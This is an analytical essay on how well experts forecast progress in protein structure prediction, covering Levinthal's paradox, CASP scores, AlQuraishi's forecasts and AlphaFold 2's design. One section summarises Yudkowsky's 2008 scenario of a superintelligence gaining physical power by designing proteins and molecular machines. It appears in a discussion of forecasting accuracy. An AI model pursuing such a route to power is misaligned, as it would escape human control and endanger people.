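Nobody in structural biology drew up a dated list of forecasts as Collins did for the genome. Most statements about what experts had expected date from after November 2020, when CASP announced that DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 had reached a median GDT_TS of 92.4. Earlier statements are more mixed, and many are hopeful.

### Anfinsen's enzyme and Levinthal's sum

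The main reason for hope was an experiment that Christian Anfinsen and his colleagues carried out at the National Institutes of Health around 1960. They studied ribonuclease, an enzyme of 124 residues, eight of which are cysteines that link in pairs and hold the folded chain together. They used chemicals to break the links and unfold the chain, and the enzyme stopped working. When they removed the chemicals, the chain refolded and recovered nearly all its activity. Eight cysteines can pair off in 7 × 5 × 3 × 1 = 105 ways, so random pairing would have restored only about 1% of the activity. The chain's sequence alone was enough to determine the right arrangement.

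If a protein's sequence determines its shape, a computer should in principle be able to work out the shape from the sequence. But the experiment gave no indication of how to do this, and Lupas and colleagues write that the relationship between sequence and structure remained elusive.

The best-known ground for doubt is a calculation by the molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal. In 1969 he considered how long a protein would need to find its shape by trying every arrangement. In the usual textbook version, the chain has 100 residues and each can take up three positions, which gives

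3¹⁰⁰ ≈ 5 × 10⁴⁷ arrangements

At ten trillion (10¹³) arrangements a second, the search would take 5 × 10³⁴ seconds, or about 1.6 × 10²⁷ years. The universe is about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old. Many proteins of this size fold in less than a second.

People have often cited this sum as evidence that computers could never predict protein structures. Levinthal himself concluded that proteins don't search at random, and suggested that short stretches of the chain settle quickly and guide the rest. Suppose a lock has 100 dials with three positions each. A thief may have to try all 3¹⁰⁰ combinations if the lock gives no sign until every dial is right, but 300 tries are enough if each dial clicks when it reaches the right position. A protein gets a weaker signal of this kind, because a wrong local arrangement usually raises its energy. In 1992 Robert Zwanzig and two colleagues calculated that a penalty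 of a few times the energy of ordinary thermal motion would reduce the folding time to a biologically reasonable one.

### What the hardness proofs proved

In the 1990s computer scientists made the doubt more rigorous by studying simplified models of folding. The most famous, the HP model, treats a protein as a string of beads on a grid, with one bead per square. Each bead is either H (it avoids water) or P (it doesn't). The best fold puts the most pairs of H beads side by side, not counting pairs that are already neighbours on the string.

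A string of 16 beads on a flat grid can take 802,075 different shapes, and a computer can check them all in moments. A string of 100 beads can take more than 10⁴¹. A large number of possibilities doesn't by itself make a problem hard. A satnav can find the shortest route between two distant towns without listing the vast number of possible routes. The difficulty of folding depends on whether a similar shortcut exists.

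Ron Unger and John Moult proved in 1993 that finding the lowest-energy fold is NP-hard in a grid model similar to the HP model, and two other groups proved the same for the HP model itself in 1998. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving every case of it could also be used to quickly solve a huge family of other problems, including many in scheduling and logic. Nobody has found such a method for any NP-hard problem.

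The theorem is about solving every case, so it allows for some strings of beads to be extremely hard to fold while most of the interesting ones are easy. Evolution has already selected for chains that fold quickly, since a chain that took years to fold would be useless to a cell. Physics Today's *Deep learning opens up protein science's next frontiers* (2021) contrasts proteins, which reliably take up characteristic shapes, with synthetic polymers, which tend to flop about. The hardest cases are therefore unlikely to be among the proteins whose shapes biologists want to predict.

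Unger and Moult similarly concluded from their own proof that natural folding can't be a search for the lowest possible energy. If so, a program doesn't have to carry out that search either. It only needs to predict the chain's final shape, and it can use information that the folding chain doesn't have, such as the measured shapes of other proteins. Levinthal's calculation therefore doesn't rule out prediction, because it counts the steps of a search that neither the protein nor the program has to make.

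Moult doesn't seem to have taken the theorem as a reason to give up. A year after publishing it he launched CASP.

### Hopes that failed on new proteins

Researchers had been announcing success since the 1970s, starting with the easier task of predicting which parts of a chain coil into helices and which lie flat in strands. Peter Chou and Gerald Fasman published simple rules for this in 1974 and reported that the rules classified well over 70% of residues correctly. In 1983 Wolfgang Kabsch and Chris Sander tested three popular methods, including that one, on 62 proteins of known structure. None classified more than 56% of residues correctly. The rules had come from the few structures known at the time and fitted those better than proteins in general.

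The claims of the early 1990s about whole structures, which led Moult to set up CASP, had a similar weakness. Once CASP tested predictions blind, progress on proteins with no known relative looked slow. According to CASP, the first reasonably accurate model of such a protein probably came in its fourth round, in 2000. For years afterwards, groups succeeded mainly with small proteins of 120 residues or fewer, until one group modelled a protein of 256 residues in the 2014 round.

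These early enthusiasts seldom named a year for the full solution, so we can't calculate a timing ratio for them. But they show how much forecasts depend on when experts are asked. If a biologist had predicted in 1990 that structure prediction would be solved in ten years, the solution would have taken three times as long as forecast.

### IBM's Blue Gene

IBM made the hopeful plan with the clearest date. In December 1999 it announced that it would spend $100 million on a supercomputer called Blue Gene and use it to study how proteins fold. IBM planned for the machine to reach one petaflop (10¹⁵ operations a second) within about five years.

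The idea was to simulate the motion of every atom. IBM's scientists set out the sums in 2001. To follow a small protein for 100 microseconds in steps of a millionth of a nanosecond takes 10¹¹ steps. Each step needs about 10¹² computer instructions, because the program has to calculate the forces between thousands of atoms in the protein and the water around it. That makes 10²³ instructions, and at a petaflop,

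10²³ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 10⁸ seconds ≈ 3 years

The fastest computer in the world, by a wide margin, would need three years to simulate a quick-folding protein folding once. At that rate, simulating a protein that takes one second to fold would take about 30,000 years.

The first Blue Gene became the world's fastest computer in November 2004, on schedule, but at only about 7% of a petaflop. IBM reached a petaflop in 2008 with a different machine, Roadrunner, which gives a timing ratio of 1.8. A Blue Gene machine reached a petaflop in 2009, which gives a ratio of 2.0.

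Blue Gene's scientists mainly wanted to learn how proteins fold, and they didn't promise a general method for predicting structures. Press coverage tended to treat the project as an attempt to solve the whole "protein folding problem", but AlphaFold 2 is the wrong standard for judging it. Blue Gene's approach, simulating the folding process, eventually worked for easy cases. In 2011 a group at D. E. Shaw Research reported that it had folded 12 small, fast-folding proteins on a computer built specially for such simulations.

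### Zhang and Skolnick, and Dill's question

By the mid-2000s, some specialists thought that protein structure prediction might be close to solved. Yang Zhang and Jeffrey Skolnick titled a 2005 paper *The protein structure prediction problem could be solved using the current PDB library*, referring to the Protein Data Bank's archive. For each of 1,489 medium-sized proteins, they removed its close relatives from the archive and always found another protein of similar shape among the rest. Their program used these as templates to build models whose typical error averaged 2.25 ångströms, about as good as a low-resolution experiment.

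They acknowledged that they had found the templates by comparing shapes, which required already knowing the protein's structure. A real predictor has only the sequence and must recognise which of the thousands of structures in the archive resembles a shape nobody has seen. The paper showed that the problem could be solved "in principle" if someone invented a good enough way to do that, but it gave no date for when that would happen.

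AlphaFold 2 partly confirmed the 2005 forecast fifteen years later, since it learned from the archive of known structures and needed no new law of physics. But by then the archive had grown from roughly 30,000 structures to about 170,000, so AlphaFold 2's success doesn't show that the 2005 archive would have been enough.

*The protein folding problem: when will it be solved?* (2007), by Ken Dill and four colleagues, divided the problem into three questions: how the sequence determines the forces that shape the chain, how to predict structures by computer, and how proteins fold so fast, which is known as Levinthal's puzzle. Its summary reported good progress on all three and said that computers now often predicted the structures of small proteins well, but it didn't say what year the problem would be solved. In August 2008, *Science* ran a news feature headlined "Problem Solved* (*sort of)".

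The prominent papers of 2005 and 2007 were optimistic about structure prediction, which suggests that the field had not given up on the problem. But they were vague about timing, and anyone who took them to mean that success was a few years away would have waited more than a decade for it.

### AlQuraishi's forecast of 2018

The most precise forecast came in December 2018 in *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, a long blog post about that year's CASP round by Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist who builds prediction programs and had taken part. DeepMind had entered for the first time, with a predecessor of its 2020 system that was also called AlphaFold, and came first in the category for proteins without templates.

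He estimated that DeepMind's result was worth about 1.8 rounds of progress at the recent rate. If the trend continued with that gain included, the problem could perhaps be called solved "in terms of gross topology" in two more rounds, or four years. He meant that programs would get the overall course of the chain right, which he put at a mean GDT_TS of about 85.

He immediately listed reasons for doubt:

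- He saw no real reason to think that the trend would continue without new ideas.
- Laboratories were not publishing new structures at an increasing rate, so waiting for more data would not help.
- On a stricter version of the score, which demands closer agreement, the best methods were still a long way from a solution.
- DeepMind could join the field for the first time only once, and its excellent engineering might not produce a second jump of the same size.

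For that last reason he thought his colleagues had gone home "a bit too optimistic". The organisers, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2019), called the progress on proteins without templates "dramatic" in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*. A peer-reviewed version of the post, *AlphaFold at CASP13* (AlQuraishi, 2019), came out the same year.

DeepMind reported that in 2020 AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 87.0 on the hardest targets, those without templates, which is the category AlQuraishi had plotted. This is a median rather than a mean, but he had given his mark only as "~ 85% or so", so it is fair to count it as reached. It took two years instead of the four he forecast, a timing ratio of 0.5. He made the forecast conditional on a trend he doubted, so he probably expected a date later than 2022, which would make the ratio lower, but he gave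 no other date at the time.

### The forecast he remembered

He gave another date afterwards. In December 2020, in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, AlQuraishi wrote that he had privately expected programs to need another ten years from 2018 to get all the details right. He would not have expected scores above 90 for most targets until the late 2020s. AlphaFold 2's median of 92.4 means that more than half its models passed that mark in 2020, so

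timing ratio = 2 years ÷ 10 years = 0.2

This is the lowest ratio for any forecast in either field, but it does not prove that the experts were far too pessimistic, because AlQuraishi made this expectation public only after the result was known. He said that he had not included it in his 2018 post.

There are good reasons to believe him. The doubts he published in 2018 are consistent with expecting the fine details to take a long time. When people on Twitter quoted the old post as a successful prediction, he turned down the credit, replying that he "most certainly had not" predicted the result. And when he first heard that DeepMind was about to declare the problem solved, he assumed it had reached a median score of about 80.

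Even so, his account of his own earlier forecast had shifted slightly. In 2018 he wrote of a mean of about 85, but in 2020 he remembered this as a median "between 70 and 90". The difference is small and doesn't particularly flatter him, but it arose even though he was a careful writer and the original text was online. The private ten-year estimate can't be checked for a similar shift because there is no original text.

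AlQuraishi pointed out that his public forecast was about right for everyone except DeepMind. He had expected a typical error of 4 ångströms by 2022, and the second-best group in 2020 was roughly on course for that. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a typical error of 1.6 ångströms.

### Pessimism recalled after the event

Other statements of surprise are weaker evidence. Venki Ramakrishnan, a structural biologist and Nobel laureate who was then president of the Royal Society, said that the advance had come "decades before many people in the field would have predicted". Much of the later talk about expert pessimism comes from this remark. But it appeared in DeepMind's own announcement, he didn't say who these people were, and "would have predicted" suggests that they may never have made a prediction.

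The day after the announcement, Why Evolution Is True's *Has the problem of protein folding been solved?* (2020) reported that before the contest people had thought AI would take at least ten years to match experiments. This is more specific but no easier to score, because it doesn't say when people made the forecast. The ratio of actual to forecast time is at most 0.2 if the ten years ran from 2018, and below 0.1 if they ran from the spring of 2020, just before the contest. Chen and colleagues wrote in 2022 that few had thought such accuracy possible, and their claim has the same weakness.

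Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people misremember their own forecasts. Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the probabilities of possible results of President Nixon's 1972 visits to Beijing and Moscow, and later asked them to recall their estimates. The students tended to recall higher probabilities than they had given for events they believed had happened. This hindsight bias makes an outcome seem more predictable than it was, so it should have led biologists to understate their surprise at AlphaFold 2.

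Other pressures work in the opposite direction, leading people to overstate their surprise. Saying "nobody expected this" flatters the winners and consoles the losers, and reporters are more likely to print it than "I thought this might happen about now". It isn't clear which effect is larger. The recollections are probably right about the direction of the error, since so many informed people agree, but we can't use them to determine whether the typical expert was wrong by five years or by thirty.

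### Looking for forecasts with a date stamp

A forecasting site could in principle settle the matter, because it records each probability on the day someone enters it. Metaculus, where members of the public forecast questions for points, had a suitable question, number 1651, on whether a breakthrough in accurately predicting protein structure would happen before 2031. The site numbers its questions roughly in order, and *Which percentage of Metaculus questions resolving in Q1 2019 will resolve positively?* (hzds, 2018), number 1490, opened on 21 December 2018, so the protein question probably opened around the beginning of 2019, soon after the first AlphaFold.

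The easily found figure for the breakthrough question is a 99% chance, from 296 forecasters, shown in a sidebar on Metaculus' *Will an Alphabet company win the general category for protein structure prediction* (2021). That page opened a year after AlphaFold 2's result, when the breakthrough had more or less happened. Testing the pessimism of 2019 would require probabilities from 2019. The wording of the breakthrough question is weak evidence of that pessimism. Its writer allowed about twelve years and evidently thought the answer was in doubt, but question writers often choose a round date without thinking it likely.

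| Statement | Due | Outcome | Timing ratio | Written down beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM: a petaflop computer for folding (1999) | About 2004 | 2008 | 1.8 | Yes |
| Zhang and Skolnick: the archive is enough in principle (2005) | No date | Partly borne out in 2020 | None | Yes |
| Dill and colleagues: good progress (2007) | No date | – | None | Yes |
| AlQuraishi: mean near 85 if the trend holds (2018) | 2022 | 2020 | 0.5 | Yes |
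| AlQuraishi: above 90 for most targets (2018) | About 2028 | 2020 | 0.2 | No, stated in 2020 |
| Why Evolution Is True: at least ten more years | 2028–2030 or later | 2020 | 0.2 or less | No, stated in 2020 |
| Ramakrishnan: "decades" | No date | 2020 | None | No, stated in 2020 |

Only one row in the table is a dated forecast of prediction accuracy published in advance, and it was too cautious by two years. So as far as anyone can tell, experts were too pessimistic in the last few years before 2020, although the famous figures of ten years or several decades come from memory. Over the whole period, however, they more often thought a solution was closer than it was.

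### Yudkowsky's claim of 2008

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, described in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) how a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) might gain power over the physical world. It would first solve the protein folding problem. It would then design proteins to order, have laboratories make them from DNA it had specified, and use them to build molecular machines.

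Yudkowsky has since recalled that some people asked how he could know the problem was solvable, and that AlphaFold 2 then solved it while being far less than a superintelligence. He was right that it was solvable. If the doubters were relying on Levinthal's calculation or the NP-hardness proofs, their argument was already poor in 2008, because cells fold proteins all the time.

He gets less credit for timing. He gave no year, so his claim has no timing ratio, and a claim about what a superintelligence could do doesn't imply that a much weaker system would do it by 2020. Someone who took protein folding as a sign of superintelligence would have wrongly concluded that AlphaFold 2 was superintelligent.

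His account of the doubters is also a recollection, and recollections can exaggerate how surprising an event was. For instance, he has recalled that superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) gave DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo a 20% chance of beating the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Just before the match, the public forecasts on Good Judgment Open and Metaculus were 65% and 64%. He may have had another group in mind, but AlphaGo's win was much less surprising by these public forecasts than by the figure he recalled.

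AlphaFold 2 vindicates Yudkowsky's view that protein structures are computable, but it solved a considerably easier problem than the one in his 2008 scenario. It predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, whereas his scenario needed a program that starts from a chemical job and returns a protein to do it, amid everything else going on in a cell or a test tube. A critic objected that AlphaFold 2 relies on a multiple sequence alignment (the sequences of related proteins, lined up so that matching positions can be compared), and so might not be good enough for inventing proteins from scratch. Yudkowsky agreed that it had not solved the full problem.

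## How AlphaFold 2 overtook the trend

AlphaFold 2 depends on a multiple sequence alignment (MSA), as its critic said. Other groups had spent a decade learning to extract structures from such alignments, and that work makes DeepMind's 2020 result look less sudden.

### Contacts from evolution

A multiple sequence alignment contains information about a protein's shape because residues that touch in the folded protein tend to change together over many generations. Carlos Outeiral, a computational biologist, gives an example in *AlphaFold 2 is here* (2021), in which two touching residues attract each other because one is negatively charged and the other positively charged. If a mutation makes the negative residue positive, the two repel and the protein may no longer fold, unless another mutation makes the other residue negative. Researchers can therefore look for columns of the alignment that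 change together and infer that those residues are in contact, which usually means within 8 ångströms of each other.

Early attempts in the 1990s had little success because they examined pairs of residues one at a time and couldn't separate direct links from indirect ones. If residue A touches B and B touches C, then A and C also tend to vary together, even if they are far apart. From about 2010, researchers used statistical models to analyze all the pairs at once (19,900 in a 200-residue protein) and find the direct links that best explained the whole pattern.

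The new methods needed many related sequences, so they benefited from the fall in sequencing costs. They made little difference in the 2014 round of CASP because most of the hardest targets had few known relatives.

### From contacts to distances

In 2016 Jinbo Xu's group improved the contact maps with a deep neural network of a kind developed to recognise images. A contact map is a grid with a row and a column for each residue, and real contacts form patterns in it. For example, the contacts between two strands that lie side by side form a diagonal line. A network that takes the whole grid as input can fill in a gap in such a line or discard an isolated false contact. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, AlQuraishi called the group's paper the first real impact of deep learning on the field.

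The first AlphaFold, in 2018, predicted distances instead of contacts. For each pair of residues it estimated the probability of each of a range of distances. If it gave a 60% chance to one distance and a 5% chance to another, the negative logarithms of those chances are

−ln 0.60 ≈ 0.5 and −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.0

These numbers work like energies because likelier distances get lower values. Adding them up over all pairs gives a score for any proposed shape. The program corrected this score for distances that are common in all proteins, added some conventional physics, and then adjusted the shape step by step to lower the score.

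Xu had also independently begun to predict distances, but his program used only the most likely distance for each pair and discarded the rest of the probabilities. DeepMind's team had tried more complicated ways of folding the chain and, according to *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, discovered only halfway through the 2018 contest that simple minimisation worked well enough. AlQuraishi guessed that about half of the team's improvement came from these fairly simple ideas and half from the engineering of the network.

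### What AlphaFold 2 changed

DeepMind rebuilt the system almost completely for 2020. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes the new design, which differed from the old one in four main ways.

**AlphaFold 2 processed the aligned sequences directly.** Earlier programs reduced the MSA to statistics about pairs of positions before passing it to the network, which lost any pattern involving three or more. AlphaFold 2 instead used attention, a technique from machine translation in which a network learns how much weight to give each part of its input. It kept one table for the sequences and another for the pairs of residues, and updated each from the other in 48 successive blocks. If the sequences suggested that residues A and B touch, the pair table might imply that C and D are also close, and the network could then use weaker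 signs of that in the sequences. The pair table also had a geometric bias built in. If A is 5 ångströms from B and B is 7 from C, then A can't be more than 12 from C, so the design let the entries for each such triangle influence one another.

**AlphaFold 2 produced coordinates end to end.** The first AlphaFold's network learned to predict distances, and a separate procedure turned them into a shape. The 2020 network placed the atoms itself. It treated residues as small free-floating triangles, started them all at the same point, and moved and turned them into position. It could break the chain temporarily, which let it adjust every part at once. Training compared the final coordinates with the measured ones, so it tuned every stage of the network for the final structure.

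**AlphaFold 2 fed its output back into the network**, normally three times, which Jumper and colleagues call recycling. To see how the predicted structure changed, they extracted one after each of the 48 blocks in all four passes, 192 in total. For one bacterial protein, the network had the right shape within the first few blocks. For a difficult coronavirus protein, it kept rearranging the pieces almost until the end.

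**AlphaFold 2 trained on its own confident predictions.** A first version of the network predicted structures for about 356,000 sequences with no measured structure. The team kept the high-confidence predictions and trained a new network from scratch, drawing 75% of the examples from them and 25% from measured structures. The new network's inputs were cropped proteins and thinned-out alignments, so it had to predict the same structures from less information.

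### What each part added

Jumper and colleagues tested which parts of the system mattered by removing them and measuring how much accuracy fell, a procedure called ablation. They report that recycling improved accuracy markedly for little extra training time, and that training on predicted structures improved it considerably. Either of the network's two mechanisms for processing triangles gave high accuracy alone, but using both worked better. A final clean-up with conventional physics fixed small violations of chemistry but didn't raise the score.

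AlQuraishi pointed out in *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* (2021) that removing the program's new three-dimensional form of attention hardly changed its accuracy as long as recycling stayed on. The result surprised him. The module that placed the residues used this attention, and many people had thought it was the key to the program's success.

AlphaFold 2's accuracy also depended on its sequence data. Jumper and colleagues reran the 2020 targets without one or both of two large databases that included DNA collected from soil and seawater. Removing one database lowered the average GDT_TS by 0.4 points, removing the other lowered it by 0.7, and removing both lowered it by 6.1. Most targets barely changed, but a few lost more than 20 points. Accuracy fell sharply when an alignment had fewer than about 30 sequences and improved little beyond 100.

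In *Starting at Go*, an essay for an award to AlphaFold's leaders, Rothman (2023) concludes that the contributions of the parts largely add up to the whole. The database figures fit this poorly, because the losses from removing each database alone, 0.4 and 0.7, add up to 1.1, far less than the 6.1 lost from removing both. Either database could largely replace the other, and recycling could apparently replace much of the three-dimensional attention. The ablations do show that AlphaFold 2's accuracy came from many improvements, so a forecaster in 2018 had no single missing invention to watch for.

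### The scores, round by round

After the 2002 round, progress on hard targets almost stopped for about ten years. Lupas and colleagues recall that some researchers wondered whether anyone would ever solve the problem. Their paper puts the best models' scores on hard targets at around 40 before the 2018 round and over 60 in that round. The overview of the 2020 round by Kryshtafovych and colleagues puts that year's figure at about 85.

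AlQuraishi's 2018 post helps fill in the earlier rounds. He used the average gain per round between 2012 and 2016 as his unit. If 2012 is at 0, 2016 is at 2, and DeepMind's gain of 1.8 puts 2018 at 3.8. He also wrote that the gain between 2014 and 2016 was about as large as DeepMind's, which puts 2014 at about 0.2.

| Round | Best GDT_TS on the hardest targets | Average rounds of progress since 2012 |
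|---|---|---|
| 2002–2012 | Roughly flat | 0 |
| 2014 | Slight rise | 0.2 |
| 2016 | About 40 | 2 |
| 2018 | Just over 60 | 3.8 |
| 2020 | About 85 | About 6 |

Since 1.8 units correspond to about 20 points, one unit is about 11 points. This conversion is rough because AlQuraishi followed the top group's average, while the other figures describe the best model from any group. Extending the conversion back to 2012 would give a score of 18, about what a random model gets, so it is usable only from 2016 onward.

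### Three lines and the result of 2020

A least-squares line through the 2012, 2014 and 2016 results rises by one unit per round and reaches 3.7 units in 2020. That is 1.7 units, or about 19 points, above the 2016 result, so the forecast for 2020 is 59 points. Including the 2018 result makes the line steeper and raises the forecast to 4.8 units, or about 71 points. Repeating only the latest gain would add 20 points to the 2018 score of 60, for a forecast of 80.

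| Rounds used for the line | Forecast for 2020 | Shortfall from the actual 85 | AlphaFold 2's lead, at the line's own rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, 2014, 2016 | 59 | 26 points | Nearly 5 years |
| 2012, 2014, 2016, 2018 | 71 | 14 points | About 2 years |
| 2016 and 2018 only | 80 | 5 points | Half a year |

All three forecasts were too low, by very different amounts. A trend line that included the ten flat years would have been even less accurate. The forecaster therefore had to decide how much of the past still applied, with only three or four data points, which were too few to settle the question.

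Specialists also had a reason to expect the curve to flatten. CASP had run a separate category for refining models since 2008, on the assumption that statistical methods could predict structures only approximately and that physics-based methods would be needed for the fine detail. Kryshtafovych and colleagues concluded in 2021 that this assumption was probably wrong. AlQuraishi had shared it, and admitted after the contest that he might have called AlphaFold 2's accuracy unachievable without simulating the physics.

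### The trend held for everyone else

The line fitted before 2018 describes the results of groups other than DeepMind well. In 2018, the second-best group, led by Yang Zhang, improved by almost exactly the average gain per round. In 2020, according to Lupas and colleagues, the second-best models for the hardest targets scored below 60, close to the line's forecast of 59. AlQuraishi also found that the runner-up performed about as well as he had expected the field to perform.

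Jumper and colleagues report a median error of 0.96 ångströms for AlphaFold 2 and 2.8 for the next-best method, excluding the worst-placed 5% of residues. Only four targets had a better model from another group. The trend was therefore a good forecast for the groups whose results it was based on, but it could not account for a group that had never competed.

The other groups benefited from DeepMind's work, however. By 2020 their automatic servers had matched the best results of 2018, partly by building on the first AlphaFold. AlQuraishi expected in 2018 that without DeepMind, other groups would have combined Xu's distances with Zhang's more sophisticated folding program, perhaps reaching the first AlphaFold's level in 2020. If so, the runner-up of 2020 might have scored lower without DeepMind.

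### Why DeepMind got there first

The data AlphaFold 2 learned from were public. By 2018 the Protein Data Bank held about 140,000 structures, the product of decades of laboratory work, and the sequence databases covered billions of proteins. AlphaFold 2 could not have been trained without these data, but every competitor had access to them, and several used one of the two large databases that DeepMind relied on. Removing both databases lowered AlphaFold 2's score by about 6 points, while its lead on the hardest targets was more than 25 points. The data help to explain why the problem became solvable around this time, but not why one group was so far ahead.

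CASP helped too, by offering a clear score, a fixed date and answers that nobody could look up. AlQuraishi reports that Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind, liked problems of this kind. CASP also made the result hard to dismiss. When the assessors saw the anonymous group's models in August 2020, one said that the group was either close to solving the problem or had cheated. As a test, Lupas and colleagues offered a membrane protein whose structure they had failed to work out from their own X-ray data for almost ten years, and the group's model let them solve it readily. But CASP had been running since 1994, so it can't explain the timing by itself.

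DeepMind's methods were new to most of its rivals. Attention came from machine translation, hiding parts of the alignment and predicting them came from language models, and training on confident predictions resembled a technique from image recognition. In *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough* (2026), Outeiral, who reviewed the AlphaFold 2 paper, recalls that almost nobody in structural biology was doing deep learning before 2018. The laboratory of David Baker, one of the field's leaders, published its first real deep-learning paper in 2019.

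The team is the hardest factor to measure. AlQuraishi credited the individual people first and DeepMind's organisation second. Experienced staff worked full time on a single goal, and the conference abstract listed 18 equal first authors. Academic researchers, by contrast, need results in their own name, and their students leave after a few years. Computing power was probably less decisive than outsiders assumed. The main training took about 11 days on 128 processor cores, and Outeiral estimates the cost at about $80,000 in 2026 prices. That excludes the failed experiments, which may have cost far more. A company's resources were not enough by themselves. The Chinese technology firm Tencent ran a strong public server in 2020 but finished well behind AlphaFold 2 on the membrane protein.

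AlQuraishi first estimated that academics would have needed ten years to match AlphaFold 2 without DeepMind, while a friend said two. After reading the full method, AlQuraishi settled on at least five or six. In July 2021, Baker's group published a program that approached AlphaFold 2's accuracy. This doesn't show that the gap was smaller, because the group had heard DeepMind outline its method at the 2020 conference and knew by then that the problem could be solved.

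The public data and the blind test made it possible for someone to solve the problem. The newer methods and the team are probably why the solution came in 2020 instead of several years later. This judgement rests on a single case, and nobody can test it by rerunning the contest without DeepMind.

### Was it a discontinuity?

People who expect AI to advance in sudden jumps have cited AlphaFold 2, while those who expect steadier progress have pointed to its predecessors. The CASP scores partly support both views.

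In AlQuraishi's units, the three gains from 2014 to 2020 were about 1.8, 1.8 and 2.2. On this scale, progress was already fast, and AlphaFold 2 was a somewhat larger gain. Outeiral remembers the first AlphaFold as a bigger advance than the field had made in a decade, but the previous round, which drew few headlines, had brought a similar gain according to AlQuraishi's figures from the time.

The 2020 round stands out more when progress is measured as a share of the remaining error. Kryshtafovych and colleagues put the practical limit in earlier rounds at about 90. The best results on hard targets were 50 points below that in 2016, 30 below in 2018 and 5 below in 2020. They closed 40% of the remaining gap in 2018 and more than 80% in 2020.

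DeepMind's lead over other competitors also grew. CASP ranks groups by adding up how far above average their models are. *Before and after AlphaFold2* reports that DeepMind scored 52.8 on the hardest targets in 2018 and the runner-up scored 36.6, a ratio of 1.4. For 2020, *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* reports totals of 244.0 and 92.1, a ratio of 2.6, although these totals cover more kinds of target. Lupas and colleagues called the 2018 result "more incremental than transformational" and the 2020 result transformational.

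How many years ahead of the trend AlphaFold 2 was depends on the baseline. It was nearly five years ahead of the trend before 2018, but only about two years ahead of the trend that includes 2018. Just after the contest, AlQuraishi compared it to having the image-recognition accuracy of 2020 in 2012, a jump of eight years. By these estimates, AlphaFold 2 would not count as a discontinuity if the term were reserved for jumps worth ten years of earlier progress. Measured against the flat decade, however, its lead has no limit, because at that rate the field would never have reached the same accuracy.

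The models' usefulness increased more clearly than their scores did. For the membrane protein, AlphaFold 2's model scored around 80 and the next-best models around 55. The next-best models got the overall course of the protein chain right but had too many local errors for researchers to interpret the X-ray data easily. A gain of 25 points can change what a laboratory can do if it makes a model accurate enough for that work, but the same gain lower on the scale may change very little.

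### What a forecaster could have seen in 2018

The best warning sign was the 2018 result, when a newcomer made nearly two rounds' worth of progress at its first attempt and beat the second-best group by an unusually large margin.

There was also obvious room for improvement. The first AlphaFold still worked from summary statistics and trained its network on distances instead of final structures. AlQuraishi and another group had each built a program in 2018 that trained end to end. Neither was competitive, because both used much less evolutionary information, but they showed that the approach could work. The transformer, the attention-based network that AlphaFold 2 adapted, had been public since 2017. AlQuraishi also thought that combining the existing methods could yield perhaps half a round of progress.

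Other evidence pointed to a slower pace. DeepMind had produced the best model for only about a third of all targets, and its median error was 6.6 ångströms, according to Rothman. AlQuraishi reasonably argued that DeepMind's entry into the field could boost progress only once, and he would have been right if the team had kept refining its first design. A fair forecast for 2020 might have centred on a score between 70 and 80, with some chance of 85 or more.

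Outsiders could not see DeepMind's most important decision, which was to start again on a new design. The company was so secretive that, according to Outeiral, its staff would not confirm to job applicants that they worked on protein structure. In an interview quoted by Rothman, Hassabis said that about six months after the 2018 contest the team realised its first design would never reach the accuracy it wanted, and he sent them "back to the drawing board". For the next six months to a year, the new system performed much worse than the old one. A forecast based on DeepMind's own test scores from that period would have put success later than 2020.

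## Forecasts made after AlphaFold 2

Forecasters might have started to expect too much after a surprise as large as AlphaFold 2. John Moult, quoted in The Decoder's *CASP15*, kept hearing that the blind test, CASP, was no longer needed. He thought this was "exactly the wrong way round".

### What "solved" covered

CASP's organisers, Kryshtafovych and colleagues, made the fairly narrow claim that AlphaFold 2 "largely solved" the structures of single protein chains. It worked best on chains with many known relatives. But many proteins work in complexes of several chains, and many switch between shapes. In 2020 nobody could reliably predict how the chains of a complex fit together or what other shapes a protein takes, and nobody could fully explain how a chain folds.

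After the 2020 round, AlQuraishi expected that researchers could solve most of the remaining cases by refining existing methods. He gave no date, so his forecast has no timing ratio. The results of the 2024 round show where refinement has been enough so far.

| Task in 2024 | Targets | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of a single chain | 54 | Best model scored 90 or more on 33 |
| Contacts between chains in a complex | 40 | Typical best score about 0.8 out of 1 |
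| Antibody or similar molecule bound to its target | 8 | Poor for three |
| Shape of an RNA molecule | 42 | Almost all poor without a template |
| Position of a drug-like molecule on a protein | Over 200 | AlphaFold 3 within about 1 ångström for half |
| Several distinct shapes of one molecule | 10 | One accurate model of an unknown shape |

AlQuraishi was right about single chains. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* calls the folds of single domains (parts of a protein that fold on their own) "nearly solved", because the best models got the overall fold of every target right. The group with the highest average score used AlphaFold with more carefully built sequence alignments, which is an engineering improvement. Most of the remaining difficulty was with large proteins. Of the 21 targets on which no group reached a score of 90, 18 came from proteins of at least 500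 residues.

Engineering also improved predictions of complexes at first. In *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough*, Outeiral recalls that within days of AlphaFold 2's release in 2021, users found that it could predict pairs of proteins if they entered two sequences with a large gap between them. Teams built on this, and accuracy rose enormously in the 2022 round. The 2024 gain was smaller and may partly reflect easier targets. The score for complexes combines the share of predicted contacts that are real with the share of real contacts that the model predicted. A model that predicts 100 contacts, 80 of them real, and misses 20 other real contacts scores 0.8. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think experiments would agree with each other more closely than that.

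Where an antibody binds its target is harder to predict because the two have not evolved together over millions of years, so their sequences contain little evidence of where they touch. In 2024, one group made fairly good predictions by combining an older, physics-based method with very large numbers of AlphaFold runs.

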